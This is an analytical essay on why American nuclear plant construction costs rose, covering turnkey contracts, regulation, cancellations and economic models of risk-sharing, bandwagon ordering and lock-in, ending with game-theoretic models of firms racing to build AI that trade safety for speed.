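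The Energy Information Administration then used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. A 1 percent increase in construction time was associated with a 1.2 percent increase in overnight cost. Utilities that managed their own construction built plants for about 35 percent less than those that hired outside managers, and only they built more cheaply as they gained experience. Plants started a year later cost 9 percent more, a figure that combines the effect of new rules with that of whatever the industry had learned. The agency could not separate the effects of regulatory changes from those of poor management, because both lengthened construction.

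Earlier researchers had reached similar conclusions about the trend from completed plants. *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject* (Komanoff 1985) reviews their work and Komanoff's own. In the mid-1970s, I. C. Bupp's team at Harvard and MIT found that the capital cost of nuclear plants had risen two to three times as fast as that of coal plants since the late 1960s. William Mooz, at the Rand Corporation, found that real costs kept rising throughout the second half of the 1970s. Mooz and Komanoff both had to convert the utilities' published accounts into constant prices, because the accounts mixed dollars from many years.

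Komanoff compared reactors with coal plants completed at the same time. The ratio of nuclear to coal capital costs rose from 1.05 in 1971 to 1.5 in 1978, even though the newer coal plants had expensive pollution controls. Reactors could cost 20 to 40 percent more to build than coal plants and still break even through cheaper fuel. He forecast a ratio of 1.75 to 2.65 for reactors finished in the mid- to late 1980s, and by 1985 the average for plants built in that decade was between 2.0 and 2.5.

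Komanoff was a critic of the industry, but that forecast was a fair test and held up. His starting point is less secure because most of the reactors completed around 1971 were turnkey plants, whose reported costs were too low. Montgomery and Quirk found that new non-turnkey reactors opening in 1972 already cost about 70 percent more per kilowatt than new coal plants.

Lewis Perl, a consultant to utilities, also found rapidly rising costs in the 1970s but argued that the rise might be temporary. According to Komanoff, Perl's data mixed the actual costs of finished plants with utilities' estimates for unfinished ones. Those estimates were nearly always too low, so including them would have made the trend look flatter than it was.

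Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined whether repeating a design had made plants cheaper to build. Across 107 American plants, the overnight cost per kilowatt rose by a factor of about 2.15 with each doubling of the total capacity built. Costs also rose within each of the four most common standard designs, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Vendors had counted on costs falling with repetition. But later plants of the same design also had to meet newer rules, so this result does not prove that builders learned nothing.

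### Crowded factories and building sites

The rush of orders could have raised costs by itself. At the end of 1965, 12 American reactors were between the application for a construction permit and commercial service, and two years later there were 51. These projects competed for the same welders, engineers, factories and reviewers. The *Electrical World* survey of March 1970 found that labor trouble had delayed 28 plants and licensing problems had delayed 25.

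Montgomery and Quirk attribute most of the cost increases before 1970 to bottlenecks, and the timing of the early overruns fits that explanation well. The average estimate for non-turnkey plants ordered in 1966 rose 54 percent, from $122 per kilowatt in January 1967 to $188 in January 1971, while general construction prices rose only about 13 percent over roughly the same period. The AEC had not yet issued its general design criteria or its rules for emergency cooling, though it was already asking for extra safety equipment plant by plant.

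Bottlenecks should have eased once the industry had dealt with the rush, but plants begun in 1970 and 1971 took an average of eleven years to build. In September 1970 the president of Westinghouse Power Systems had predicted that, after the rush, plants would consistently take five years from order to operation. Utilities ordered another 75 reactors in 1972 and 1973, which must have strained suppliers again. But the Energy Information Administration found that later plants also used far more labor and material. A shortage of welders can raise their wages and delay a plant, but it does not obviously explain the extra material.

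### Slower permits

The average time to obtain a construction permit rose from about 12 months for applications filed in 1966 to 38 months for those filed in 1970. Opponents of nuclear power were becoming more active in the hearings, and many people in the industry blamed them. Another count, by application, gives nearly the same averages and separates the contested cases:

| Year of application | Uncontested applications | Average months | Contested applications | Average months |
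|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 7 | 8.7 | 6 | 13.8 |
| 1968 | 5 | 16.0 | 4 | 31.3 |
| 1970 | 3 | 28.3 | 9 | 40.8 |

If opponents had contested the same share of applications in 1970 as in 1966, the average would still have been about 34 months:

(7 ÷ 13) × 28.3 + (6 ÷ 13) × 40.8 ≈ 34

The larger number of contested cases therefore explains only about four months of the increase. Almost all of the increase came from longer reviews of both contested and uncontested applications. Opponents were still partly responsible for these longer reviews, because the AEC's staff took more time over any application that someone might challenge. Opponents' arguments also led to new requirements for every plant, including antitrust reviews from 1970.

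In July 1971 a federal court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the AEC had to consider all the environmental effects of a reactor. The ruling helps explain the long wait for applications filed in 1970, most of which were still pending. It cannot explain much of the delay for 1968 applications, which already took an average of 27 months, and a shortage of reviewers is a better explanation for those.

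Slower permits would have raised costs mainly by exposing utilities to higher prices. Utilities could not start full construction without a permit, so they had relatively little money tied up while they waited. If prices rose by 5 percent a year, 26 extra months would add about 11 percent to the cost.

Bupp found that a plant's cost was strongly related to how long licensing took, but not to how long construction took. He suggested, as one explanation, that a long review usually meant more design changes. The Energy Information Administration later found a strong relationship between cost and construction time. The results may differ because Bupp had data on only the earliest plants.

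### New rules, unfinished designs and size

The most direct estimate of the cost of regulation is the AEC's 1974 calculation that safety and environmental changes required between 1971 and 1973 would add about $90 per kilowatt to a 1,000-megawatt plant. The average initial cost estimate was $282 per kilowatt higher for plants ordered in 1973 than for those ordered in 1971. By this rough comparison, the new rules account for about a third of the increase. Some individual rules were fairly cheap. *Electrical World* reported in 1971 that changes to emergency cooling would add $4 million to the cost of a typical reactor, or about $4 per kilowatt for a 1,000-megawatt plant.

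These sums leave out the cost of disruption. By October 1972, according to the same magazine, 48 plants had suffered construction delays since the effects of the Calvert Cliffs ruling became apparent. A rule that requires a new pipe may also force workers to remove a finished wall, and a regulator's estimate is unlikely to include that work.

Later evidence suggests that this indirect cost was large. Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of one standard Westinghouse design into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, produced 72 percent of the increase. The researchers then studied the containment building in more detail, up to 2017. About 30 percent of its cost increase came from safety staff and inspectors interrupting the work. Another 30 percent came from research and development, including a new design with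 much thicker steel, and the remaining 40 percent came from other declines in productivity.

The containment makes up only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost, and researchers had to judge what had caused each change. The figures also begin in 1976, after many of the boom's plants had entered service, so they cannot explain the first overruns.

*A Review of Light Water Reactor Costs and Cost Drivers* (Dawson and Sabharwall, 2017) estimates that strict quality control, one part of nuclear regulation, accounts for 23 percent of what a reactor builder spends on concrete and 41 percent of what it spends on steel. Dropping those standards would reduce costs noticeably but would not by itself reverse a fourfold increase.

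Builders often started before engineers had settled the details, which made every change more expensive. Montgomery and Quirk cite reports that inadequate initial design contributed to delays and rebuilding at Indian Point 2 and Surry 1. But designs had been incomplete from the beginning, so they cannot be the only reason costs kept rising. More likely, incomplete designs made plants vulnerable to new rules. The longer a plant took to finish, the more new rules it faced, and each one could delay it further.

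Size contributed too. The Energy Information Administration estimated that a plant 25 percent larger would cost 12 percent less per kilowatt if it took no longer to build. In practice it took 18 percent longer, which went with a 22 percent higher cost. The combined effect is a small increase:

0.88 × 1.22 ≈ 1.07

At this rate, doubling a plant's size raises its cost per kilowatt by about 25 percent. General Electric's 1964 price list had implied a 20 percent reduction. A plant twice as large would therefore cost about 56 percent more than the list suggested (1.25 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.56). This could explain a good part of the early overruns, but it explains less of what came later, because utilities were already ordering 1,100-megawatt reactors in 1967.

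No single cause explains the cost overruns across the whole period. Bottlenecks and misplaced confidence in large plants are plausible causes of the overruns up to about 1970. The much larger increases after that coincided with new rules, which builders with incomplete designs were badly prepared to meet.

### The argument that reactors were cheap until the rules changed

Devanney puts much more weight on regulation. He argues that by the late 1960s reactors could produce electricity as cheaply as coal, when coal was about as cheap as it had ever been. Of the fourteen turnkey plants in his list, only one cost more than $2,000 per kilowatt in today's money. Experience should then have made reactors even cheaper, but in his view the AEC's changing rules prevented it.

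In his account, utilities accepted the changes because they could pass the cost on to customers. State regulators would allow this as long as nuclear power seemed no more expensive than coal. The price of coal therefore set the only limit on what a reactor could cost, and when coal became more expensive, reactors did too.

Lang (2017), in *Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960's*, makes a similar case using a longer record. He finds that costs fell from 1954 until about 1967, then rose in all seven countries he examined. He calculates that nuclear power could now cost about a tenth of what it does if progress had not been disrupted.

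The cost figures for Devanney's fourteen plants come from Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus's *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). They collected the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built. They found that costs rose rapidly in the United States, rose more slowly in many other countries and sometimes fell, and concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive. Nordhaus, in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, emphasizes the delays and soaring costs that followed the Three Mile Island accident. The accident can't explain the overruns in Montgomery and Quirk's comparison, because the comparison ends more than two years before it.

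In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) reject most of this. They say the early demonstration reactors were too small and too different to show a useful trend, and the turnkey plants were a special case. From the 1970s onward, they find falling costs only in South Korea, where the national utility supplied the figures and nobody had independently audited them. They also complain that Lovering and colleagues had not released their data.

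Their other main objection is that overnight costs leave out interest, which is a large expense for a plant that takes ten years to build. They are right that a buyer has to pay it. But Komanoff, a critic of the industry, warned against overstating its importance. He argued that with interest at 10 percent, customers are no worse off paying $3.3 billion for a reactor next year than $3.0 billion today. His comparison ignores the year of electricity they lose while they wait. Overnight cost is still the better measure for finding out why reactors came to need so much more work to build.

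*Can America Build Nuclear Again*, a more recent comparison from the Washington think tank AEI, plots 91 American and 66 French reactors by the date construction began. It shows both cost and construction time rising sharply in the United States, which confirms the trend but does not settle its cause.

### The argument that vendors' losses hid the real cost

Recorded costs for American nuclear plants were lowest in the years of the turnkey plants. If the figures for those plants reflect what utilities paid, vendor discounts explain part of the apparent fall in costs before 1967, and the end of those discounts explains part of the later rise.

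Devanney says that Lovering and colleagues tried to record actual costs rather than contract prices. But he thinks they used the $90 million figure for Oyster Creek, which may be the cost to the utility.

Whether costs jumped when ordinary plants succeeded the turnkey ones depends on the figures used for the turnkey plants. Across the thirteen plants on Mooz's list, the utilities' reported costs average about $148 per kilowatt, and the modeled costs average about $276. The four non-turnkey reactors that opened in 1972 averaged about $237, which is 60 percent above the reported average but below the modeled one.

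The model may be wrong, but two similar plants can be compared without it. Nine Mile Point had a General Electric reactor of about the same size as Oyster Creek's, but no turnkey contract. Utilities ordered both in 1963, and both entered service in 1969. Nine Mile Point cost $262 per kilowatt, compared with the $163 reported for Oyster Creek. The two plants faced the same federal regulators at the same time, so rule changes probably do not explain the gap.

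Oyster Creek would have cost about $144 million at Nine Mile Point's cost per kilowatt, which is less than the model's $170 million but far more than the $90 million Devanney relies on. Comparing only two plants can be misleading because sites and wages differ, but these two are the closest match in the record.

Costs at other plants support Devanney's argument, as some utilities evidently could build large reactors cheaply without a vendor absorbing the overruns. Florida Power and Light bought two reactors at Turkey Point without a turnkey contract, and they cost $143 and $161 per kilowatt when they opened in 1972 and 1973, though they had the advantage of joining an existing power station. In South Carolina, Duke's three Oconee reactors cost about $489 million by the AEC's figures, or $186 per kilowatt, and the last opened as late as 1974.

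Federal rules alone cannot explain why other utilities could not build as cheaply as Duke did at Oconee. The two Peach Bottom reactors in Pennsylvania, which Philadelphia Electric ordered in 1966, opened in 1974 at an average of $358 per kilowatt, nearly twice the cost of Oconee. Duke managed its own construction, which the Energy Information Administration found to be a large advantage. Even so, Duke's first reactor cost about twice its estimate of $93 per kilowatt.

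The later record also counts against Devanney's claim that the cost of coal set the limit on nuclear costs. By the 1980s, Komanoff expected electricity from new reactors to cost 70 to 80 percent more than coal power over the reactors' lifetimes, well above the supposed limit. Devanney could answer that state regulators had approved the plants based on much lower forecasts, and Komanoff himself complains that official estimates reassured the regulators for too long.

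Devanney and Komanoff disagree about nuclear power, but both think that changing safety requirements were a major reason its cost rose after 1970. Komanoff also blames managers who could not cope with the changes. The evidence supports their shared view, but it gives much less support to the idea that reactors generally cost as little in the 1960s as the turnkey figures suggest.

The vendors' construction accounts would be the best evidence for settling the dispute. For each turnkey plant, they should record the hours of labor and the quantities of steel, concrete and pipe, month by month. If Devanney is right, labor and materials should have stayed close to the original bid until the AEC asked for a change, but if the vendors underestimated the work, both should have exceeded the bid from the start. Records of each design change would also show whether a regulator, an engineer's mistake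 or a late delivery had caused it. The Energy Information Administration called for detailed histories of this kind in 1986, because it could not separate the effects of bad management from those of new rules in its own figures.

Another check is to compare a reactor with a coal plant that the same utility built at the same time and in the same area, since both would have faced similar wages and shortages of workers. If the reactor exceeded its cost estimate by much more, that would suggest a cause specific to nuclear power, but the comparison could not separate the effect of regulation from the difficulty of the technology.

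### The cancellations

Utilities built most of the reactors they ordered in 1966 and 1967. Cancellations came later and fell mainly on the second wave of orders, which peaked in 1972 and 1973:

| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors canceled |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 15 | 1 |
| 1971 | 21 | 1 |
| 1972 | 38 | 5 |
| 1973 | 37 | 5 |
| 1974 | 33 | 11 |
| 1975 | 4 | 6 |
| 1976 | 3 | 10 |

In 1972 several utilities, including Florida Power and Light, cited rising costs and delays as reasons for choosing coal over planned reactors. By 1973 some companies could no longer raise the money. Georgia's main electric utility postponed two reactors that March after the state refused it a rate increase. In 1974, higher energy prices and a recession slowed the growth in demand for electricity, leaving utilities with more plants on order than they needed.

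That year, utilities delayed about 36 percent of the reactors under construction. *Electrical World* reported that most of these delays were the utilities' own decision and averaged two years. This is further evidence against attributing long construction times to regulators alone.

The accident at Three Mile Island made matters worse, but utilities had made 40 percent of their nuclear cancellations before it happened, according to Koomey and colleagues.

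### Who paid

General Electric and Westinghouse paid for most of the overruns on the turnkey plants, which benefited their customers. The Chicago utility Commonwealth Edison had six large reactors that cost about half the national average, though Komanoff notes that General Electric had built four of them as loss leaders. In 1978 the utility said that the six were saving roughly 40 percent compared with coal, a comparison Komanoff considers biased.

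For the other plants, the utility paid for overruns first, and customers repaid it if the state commission allowed the cost into the rate base. If the commission refused, shareholders bore the loss. Capital made up about 70 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, so the Energy Information Administration calculated that tripling the construction cost would raise the electricity's price by about 140 percent.

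Customers who paid for the early overruns did not necessarily lose money. The few reactors that opened in 1973 had cost much more than their owners expected, but coal had become more expensive too. In 1974, after fuel prices had jumped, electricity from these reactors cost about 1.46 cents per kilowatt-hour, including capital, compared with 1.84 cents from coal plants of the same age.

The losses on later plants were much larger. In 1985 Komanoff estimated that losses on the fifty or so reactors that utilities had finished or canceled since 1982, or were still building, might reach $100 billion. Investors, customers and regulators were already fighting over how to divide them. Regulators could protect customers by refusing to let a utility charge them for the losses, but some utilities had borrowed so much that a refusal might have bankrupted them.

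## Economic models of fixed-price selling, bandwagon buying and racing

The main economic theory of the turnkey contracts also starts from the question of who pays for an overrun. Burness, Montgomery and Quirk (1980) treat the contracts as a case study in how regulated companies share risk. Montgomery and Quirk had published a similar argument in 1978. *The Turnkey Era in Nuclear Power*, the 1980 paper, argues that the period makes sense only if one separates two risks that a turnkey price covered together: the technical risk that a large reactor would not work, and the cost risk that it would work but cost more than expected.

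### Which risk belonged to whom

A utility had little reason to take the technical risk alone, because other utilities could learn from its experience for free. Suppose ten utilities would each gain $10 million from knowing that large reactors work, and the first buyer expects to lose $30 million finding out. Together they would gain $100 million, but none of them would spend $30 million to gain $10 million. A vendor that hopes to sell to all ten can afford the experiment if later sales let it keep more than $3 million of each customer's gain. Montgomery and Quirk argue that the vendors were in this position, because they could "capture the rents from a successful demonstration program".

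The utility could bear the cost risk more easily than the vendor, because it could recover an overrun from its customers. Suppose a plant has a 75% chance of costing $66 million and a 25% chance of costing $100 million. The average is $74.5 million, so a vendor quoting a fixed price must charge at least that much to avoid losing money over many sales. A utility that can pass on the overrun would rather sign an ordinary contract and hope for $66 million.

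The theory therefore predicts that vendors will offer fixed prices while buyers doubt the technology and stop doing so once the doubts have gone. This broadly fits the order of events, since turnkey sales began when utilities would not risk buying a large reactor and ended when they were buying large reactors on ordinary terms.

On a closer look, the timing fits the theory less well. When General Electric withdrew its offer in June 1966, no large light water reactor had yet run in the country. Montgomery and Quirk say that good news from the building sites of San Onofre and Connecticut Yankee had calmed the utilities, but good news during construction doesn't show whether a reactor will run well. The theory explains why buyers stopped asking for protection, but the technical risk remained, and from mid-1966 most buyers carried it along with the cost risk.

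It also assumes that the vendors who paid for the demonstration would benefit from it, but some of the benefit evidently went to companies that had not paid. Babcock and Wilcox and Combustion Engineering sold no turnkey plants and still won almost a third of the orders in 1967. Two other manufacturers, General Atomics and Allis-Chalmers, did offer fixed prices near the Oyster Creek level, according to Montgomery and Quirk, but all thirteen plants on Mooz's list went to General Electric and Westinghouse.

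General Electric's foreign sales are also hard to explain as a way of demonstrating the technology. The company was still offering turnkey contracts abroad in 1978, long after large reactors had run in the United States. Foreign buyers may instead have had less confidence in their own builders, or competition from other exporters may have forced General Electric to keep the offer.

### What a fixed price does to the builder

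Moral hazard is the tendency of someone who is protected from a cost to take less care to avoid it. One example is the turnkey builder's temptation to install equipment that was cheap to buy but expensive to run.

The builder of a 500-megawatt plant might save $5 million by installing cheaper equipment that adds $1 million a year to the utility's fuel and repair costs. At the 12 percent annual charge used earlier, an extra $5 million of capital costs the utility $0.6 million a year, so the better equipment would save it $0.4 million a year overall. But a builder working for a fixed price still gains $5 million by choosing the cheaper equipment. For this reason, Montgomery and Quirk think a utility might sensibly prefer an ordinary contract even if the plant cost more to build.

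Ordinary contracts also create moral hazard. A construction company that is reimbursed for its costs has little reason to keep them down, and the utility has less reason to insist if it can pass the costs on to its customers. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities built more cheaply when they managed the work themselves, which is consistent with outside managers being less careful with the utility's money. Experience could also explain the finding, since utilities that managed their own construction tended to build more often.

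The evidence of moral hazard at the turnkey plants is weak. Oyster Creek had bad welds, but so did Nine Mile Point, which had no turnkey contract. A fair test would compare repair bills and running time at turnkey and ordinary plants of the same design and age.

### Selling at a loss until costs fall

General Electric's reported plan to break even on three plants depended on a learning curve. The risk-sharing theory does not require one, because a vendor could profit from a demonstration even if its costs never fell.

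If costs fall by 20 percent with each doubling of output, the cost of plant number *n* is:

cost of plant *n* = cost of first plant × *n*<sup>−0.32</sup>

If they fall by only 10 percent, the exponent is −0.15. Adding up the costs and comparing them with steady sales at $66 million each gives the number of plants a vendor must build before it has recovered its early losses:

| Cost of the first plant ($ million) | Plants needed if costs fall 20% per doubling | Plants needed if costs fall 10% per doubling |
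|---|---|---|
| 79 | 3 | 7 |
| 100 | 9 | 42 |
| 170 | 57 | about 1,500 |

The last row uses the AEC model's disputed figure for Oyster Creek, which may include interest. Even in the middle row, a vendor has to be right about both the first plant's cost and the rate of learning. With a first plant costing $100 million and a 20 percent learning rate, its accumulated loss peaks at about $52 million after the third plant, the point at which General Electric expected to break even. If learning is half as fast, the vendor needs 42 plants instead of nine to recover its losses.

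The table also assumes that the vendor keeps building the same plant. General Electric kept enlarging its reactors, and after June 1966 it mostly left construction to others, giving up much of the chance to learn from building whole plants. By then it can't have been relying on construction experience to recover its losses.

Loss-leader pricing can be profitable even if costs do not fall, because the profit comes from selling something else. Suppose a vendor earns $4 million on each reactor that it sells without the rest of the plant. It would need ten such sales to recover an initial loss of $40 million, and 152 to recover the $608 million loss that the AEC's model implies for General Electric. Utilities ordered 87 reactors from all the vendors between 1963 and 1969. Fuel contracts would add to the assumed $4 million, but loss-leader pricing could have made sense only for a loss far smaller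 than the one the model implies.

The theories differ on the vendors' motive, but in all of them the vendors badly misjudged their costs. None of them explains a loss of this size as a sensible plan.

### Fixed prices in Georgia and South Carolina

A harder test of the risk-sharing theory began in 2008, when the main electric utilities in Georgia and South Carolina each ordered two reactors of a new design, the AP1000, from Westinghouse and a construction partner. The contracts fixed much of the price or tied it to published indexes. In late 2015 Westinghouse bought the construction business and took on more of the cost risk. The South Carolina owners then agreed to pay more to fix nearly all of the remaining cost, and the increase is the insurance premium that Montgomery and Quirk describe.

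The premium was far too small. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy on March 29, 2017. That July, the South Carolina owners abandoned their reactors after spending about $9 billion. Georgia's utility and its partners took over the work on theirs, and the second of their two reactors entered service in April 2024. The two cost more than $30 billion, over twice the first estimate. Westinghouse's Japanese parent, Toshiba, paid the two groups of owners the nearly $6 billion it had guaranteed. The owners and their customers bore most of the remaining cost.

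This supports the view that utilities are better placed to bear cost risk. The theory leaves out, however, that a fixed price protects the buyer only up to the amount the vendor can pay. General Electric could afford to honor its contracts at a loss in the 1960s, but Westinghouse could not in 2017, so the cost risk went back to the buyers when the plants were half built. The comparison is limited because the AP1000 was also new to American builders, and some of the overrun came from technical problems, a risk that the vendor should bear under the theory.

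Several deals from 2025 and 2026 divide the risks in a way closer to what Montgomery and Quirk would expect. In August 2025 TVA agreed to buy electricity from a small salt-cooled reactor that Kairos Power, a California company, plans to build in Tennessee with Google's backing. TVA pays only for the power it receives, so the developer and its backers carry the risk of an unproven design. In January 2026 Meta agreed to help pay for early work on two sodium-cooled reactors by TerraPower, so a large customer has taken on part of the role that General Electric played at Oyster Creek.

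Buyers carry more of the cost risk where the design is familiar. In July 2025 the British government approved Sizewell C, a near copy of a plant already under construction, and households help pay for it through their bills before it opens. Ontario's publicly owned utility instead shares savings and overruns with the reactor supplier and the builders on the small boiling water reactors it began building in 2025.

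### The incentive to own an expensive plant

In 1962, Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson published the best-known model of why a utility might prefer a costly plant. In their model, if regulators allow a company a higher return than it pays for its capital, every extra dollar invested brings its owners a profit, so the company will choose production methods that use more capital than the cheapest one.

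At an allowed return of 7 percent and a cost of capital of 6 percent, each additional $10 million of plant earns the owners $100,000 a year above the cost of financing it. The incentive to add plant disappears if the two rates are equal, and if the cost of capital rises above the allowed return, each new plant makes the owners poorer.

A utility deciding in 1966 would have looked at expected costs, and buyers did not expect reactors to cost much more than coal plants. TVA expected its reactors to cost slightly less. If a private company expected a 500-megawatt reactor to cost $10 per kilowatt more than a coal plant, choosing the reactor would add only $5 million to its rate base and earn its owners about $50,000 a year. The turnkey discount further weakened this incentive to choose a reactor by making the plant cheaper.

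The model is a weak explanation for the rush of orders in 1966 and 1967, but it better explains what utilities did once costs had begun to rise. A utility also earns a return on any cost overrun its regulator accepts, so it has less reason to resist one. The model also fits the cancellations of the 1970s, when interest rates rose and some states refused rate increases.

### When other people's orders look like evidence

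Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in 1992 that careful buyers can produce a bandwagon, although Philip Sporn's use of that word suggests that reactor buyers were not thinking for themselves. In the 1992 model, people decide one after another. Each has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not why.

Suppose each utility's own study of reactors is right 70 percent of the time, and that before any study reactors have an even chance of being the better choice. The first two utilities each order if their own study is favorable, and both do order. The third utility gets an unfavorable study but can infer from those orders that the first two studies were favorable. Two favorable studies and one unfavorable study leave a 70 percent chance that reactors are the better choice, so the third utility orders anyway. The fourth utility is in the same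 position, because the third would have ordered whatever its study found. From then on every utility orders regardless of its own study, so further orders add no information about reactors.

If reactors are in fact the worse choice and the studies are independent, the first two studies are both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. If all the utilities work from the same vendor's price list, their studies will tend to be wrong together, and in the extreme case the probability rises to 30 percent. Most buyers in 1966 relied on figures from a few vendors.

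The turnkey discount could mislead utilities further. Jersey Central's order was evidence only that a reactor was worth buying at a guaranteed price of $132 per kilowatt, not that one was worth buying without a guarantee. Of the 32 reactors ordered from 1963 through 1966, 11 were turnkey plants, so a utility that counted orders without checking the contract terms would have overestimated the industry's confidence. Utilities knew about turnkey contracts, but their own estimates for ordinary plants were close to the turnkey prices, which suggests that they did not correct for the difference.

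In the model, a modest piece of public news can also stop such a rush, because later orders add no information. The evidence for this is mixed. General Electric admitted in early 1967 that it was losing money on its turnkey plants, yet utilities placed more orders that year than in 1966. Orders then fell by about half in 1968 and again in 1969 as costs and delays became public. This looks more like a gradual response to accumulating evidence, which is how Montgomery and Quirk read it. Bandwagon buying could still have played a part, since some utilities may have followed TVA while others did serious studies.

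### Locked in to one kind of reactor

Copying can also determine which reactor everyone buys. In a 1990 model by the economist Robin Cowan, each purchase of a technology makes the next one cheaper through learning and reveals something about how good the technology is. Buyers choose whatever looks best at the time. A technology with an early lead can therefore take the whole market, even if a neglected rival would have ended up better.

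Suppose two reactor types each cost $100 million at first. Each time the number built doubles, the cost per plant falls by 10 percent for type A and 20 percent for type B. The navy happens to build 16 of type A. The next one costs about $66 million, compared with $100 million for the first of type B, so every utility buys A. Type B would cost about $41 million after 16 plants, but no single buyer will pay for the expensive early ones.

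Cowan thought that something like this happened with light water reactors, which got their head start from the American submarine program. The history fits the first half of his model well. Naval work gave Westinghouse its design, government money supported early plants, and the turnkey sales came while other reactor types were less developed. General Atomics, which was developing a gas-cooled reactor, also offered a fixed price but did not overcome the light water reactor's lead.

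The second half is harder to test, because nobody knows what a thousand gas-cooled reactors would have cost. The light water reactor's lead can't have rested on falling construction costs, because American costs rose as the industry built more of these reactors. Trained staff, existing suppliers and regulators who already knew the design more likely explain why it stayed ahead. Cowan's model concerns the choice among reactors, so it does little to explain why utilities wanted reactors instead of coal plants.

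### A race in which safety costs speed

A separate group of models, most of them about artificial intelligence, focuses on danger to the public, which the models so far leave out. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman presented one of the first in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), and they say their model can apply to other technologies where the first to finish gains a large advantage.

In the model, each of several competing teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 they value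 a rival's success as much as their own, and at *e* = 1 they consider it as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes disaster slightly more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in *n* when there are *n* teams. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

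*s* × *e* ÷ *µ* = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

With two teams, maximum enmity and *µ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Neither team wants this, but a team that took more care on its own would mainly make the other more likely to win. Halving the enmity raises safety to 1 and removes the risk.

The formulas for better-informed teams give worse results. At maximum enmity the chance of disaster is:

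| Teams | *µ* | No one knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Raising *µ* makes skill more important than risk-taking, so the teams gain less by cutting corners. Information is harmful here because a team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. This result depends on Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that teams cannot use information to make their work safer, though in real engineering that is one of its main uses.

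### Two models from 2026

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model budgets instead of random capabilities. Their firms are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts more of the total to speed and makes catastrophe more likely.

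They also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, each firm expects to lose rather than gain if someone achieves AGI, but the firms still race. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

An example with invented numbers shows why a firm might join a race even if every firm would prefer that nobody raced. Suppose the firm values winning at 1 and a catastrophe at −3. If it stays out, its rivals still race and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, so its expected value is −0.60. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 21 percent, but it has a 20 percent chance of winning, so its expected value is 0.20 − 0.63, or −0.43. The firm therefore does better by joining.

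Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, more resources may make the race safer because the firms can spend some of them on precautions. Limiting developers' computing power could therefore make a catastrophe more likely.

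In *AI Safety and Competition*, a Toulouse School of Economics working paper, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) ask when firms will release a product that may be unsafe. Two firms each choose whether to release in the first period or spend that period testing. A firm that has the market to itself earns a profit of 1 per period from a safe product. An unsafe product costs its maker a liability *L*. The first firm to release a safe product keeps a share *k* of the market, more than half, when the other firm enters.

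The simplest case is one where tests always find the problem. Waiting is then best for the two firms jointly whenever a release without testing loses money on average. But each firm also stands to gain by arriving first. Take a liability of 9, a leader's share of 80 percent, equal weight on both periods, and moderately similar products (a correlation of 0.5 between their risks):

| Chance a product is unsafe | Average result of releasing untested | Gain from arriving first | What the firms do |
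|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | −0.10 | 0.25 | Both release at once |
| 13% | −0.30 | 0.24 | Both release or both wait |
| 16% | −0.60 | 0.23 | Both wait |

In the first row, both firms release their products early even though they would jointly prefer to test them, which the paper calls a race to the bottom. In the middle row, each firm releases early only if it expects the other to. If both enter, they split the market and therefore the expected loss, so fear of missing out can lead both to release early.

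Competition can also make firms too slow. If tests are poor and the two products are very similar, a firm learns more by watching its rival's release than by testing its own product. Both may then wait for the other, even when they would be jointly better off finding out how the products perform. American utilities were in a similar position around 1962, when no one wanted to buy the first large reactor but everyone would have liked to see one run. The model describes 1966 poorly, because utilities then ordered reactors before the first results were in, even though they had more to gain by waiting than in 1962.

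### Are more competitors more dangerous?

The two 2026 papers differ on the effect of adding competitors, partly because they address different questions. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that each added firm makes the race riskier. Choi and colleagues compare only one firm with two, and find that the second can lead to releases that are too early or too late, depending on the quality of testing and how similar the products are.

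The disagreement is sharper with an earlier paper by one of the same researchers. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more reduces recklessness. In his model, catastrophe depends only on the player who imposes the fewest restraints. The benefit of being slightly more reckless than everyone else is proportional to (*N* − 1) ÷ *N*², where *N* is the number of players. This falls from 0.25 for two players to 0.22 for three and 0.19 for four, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest with more players.

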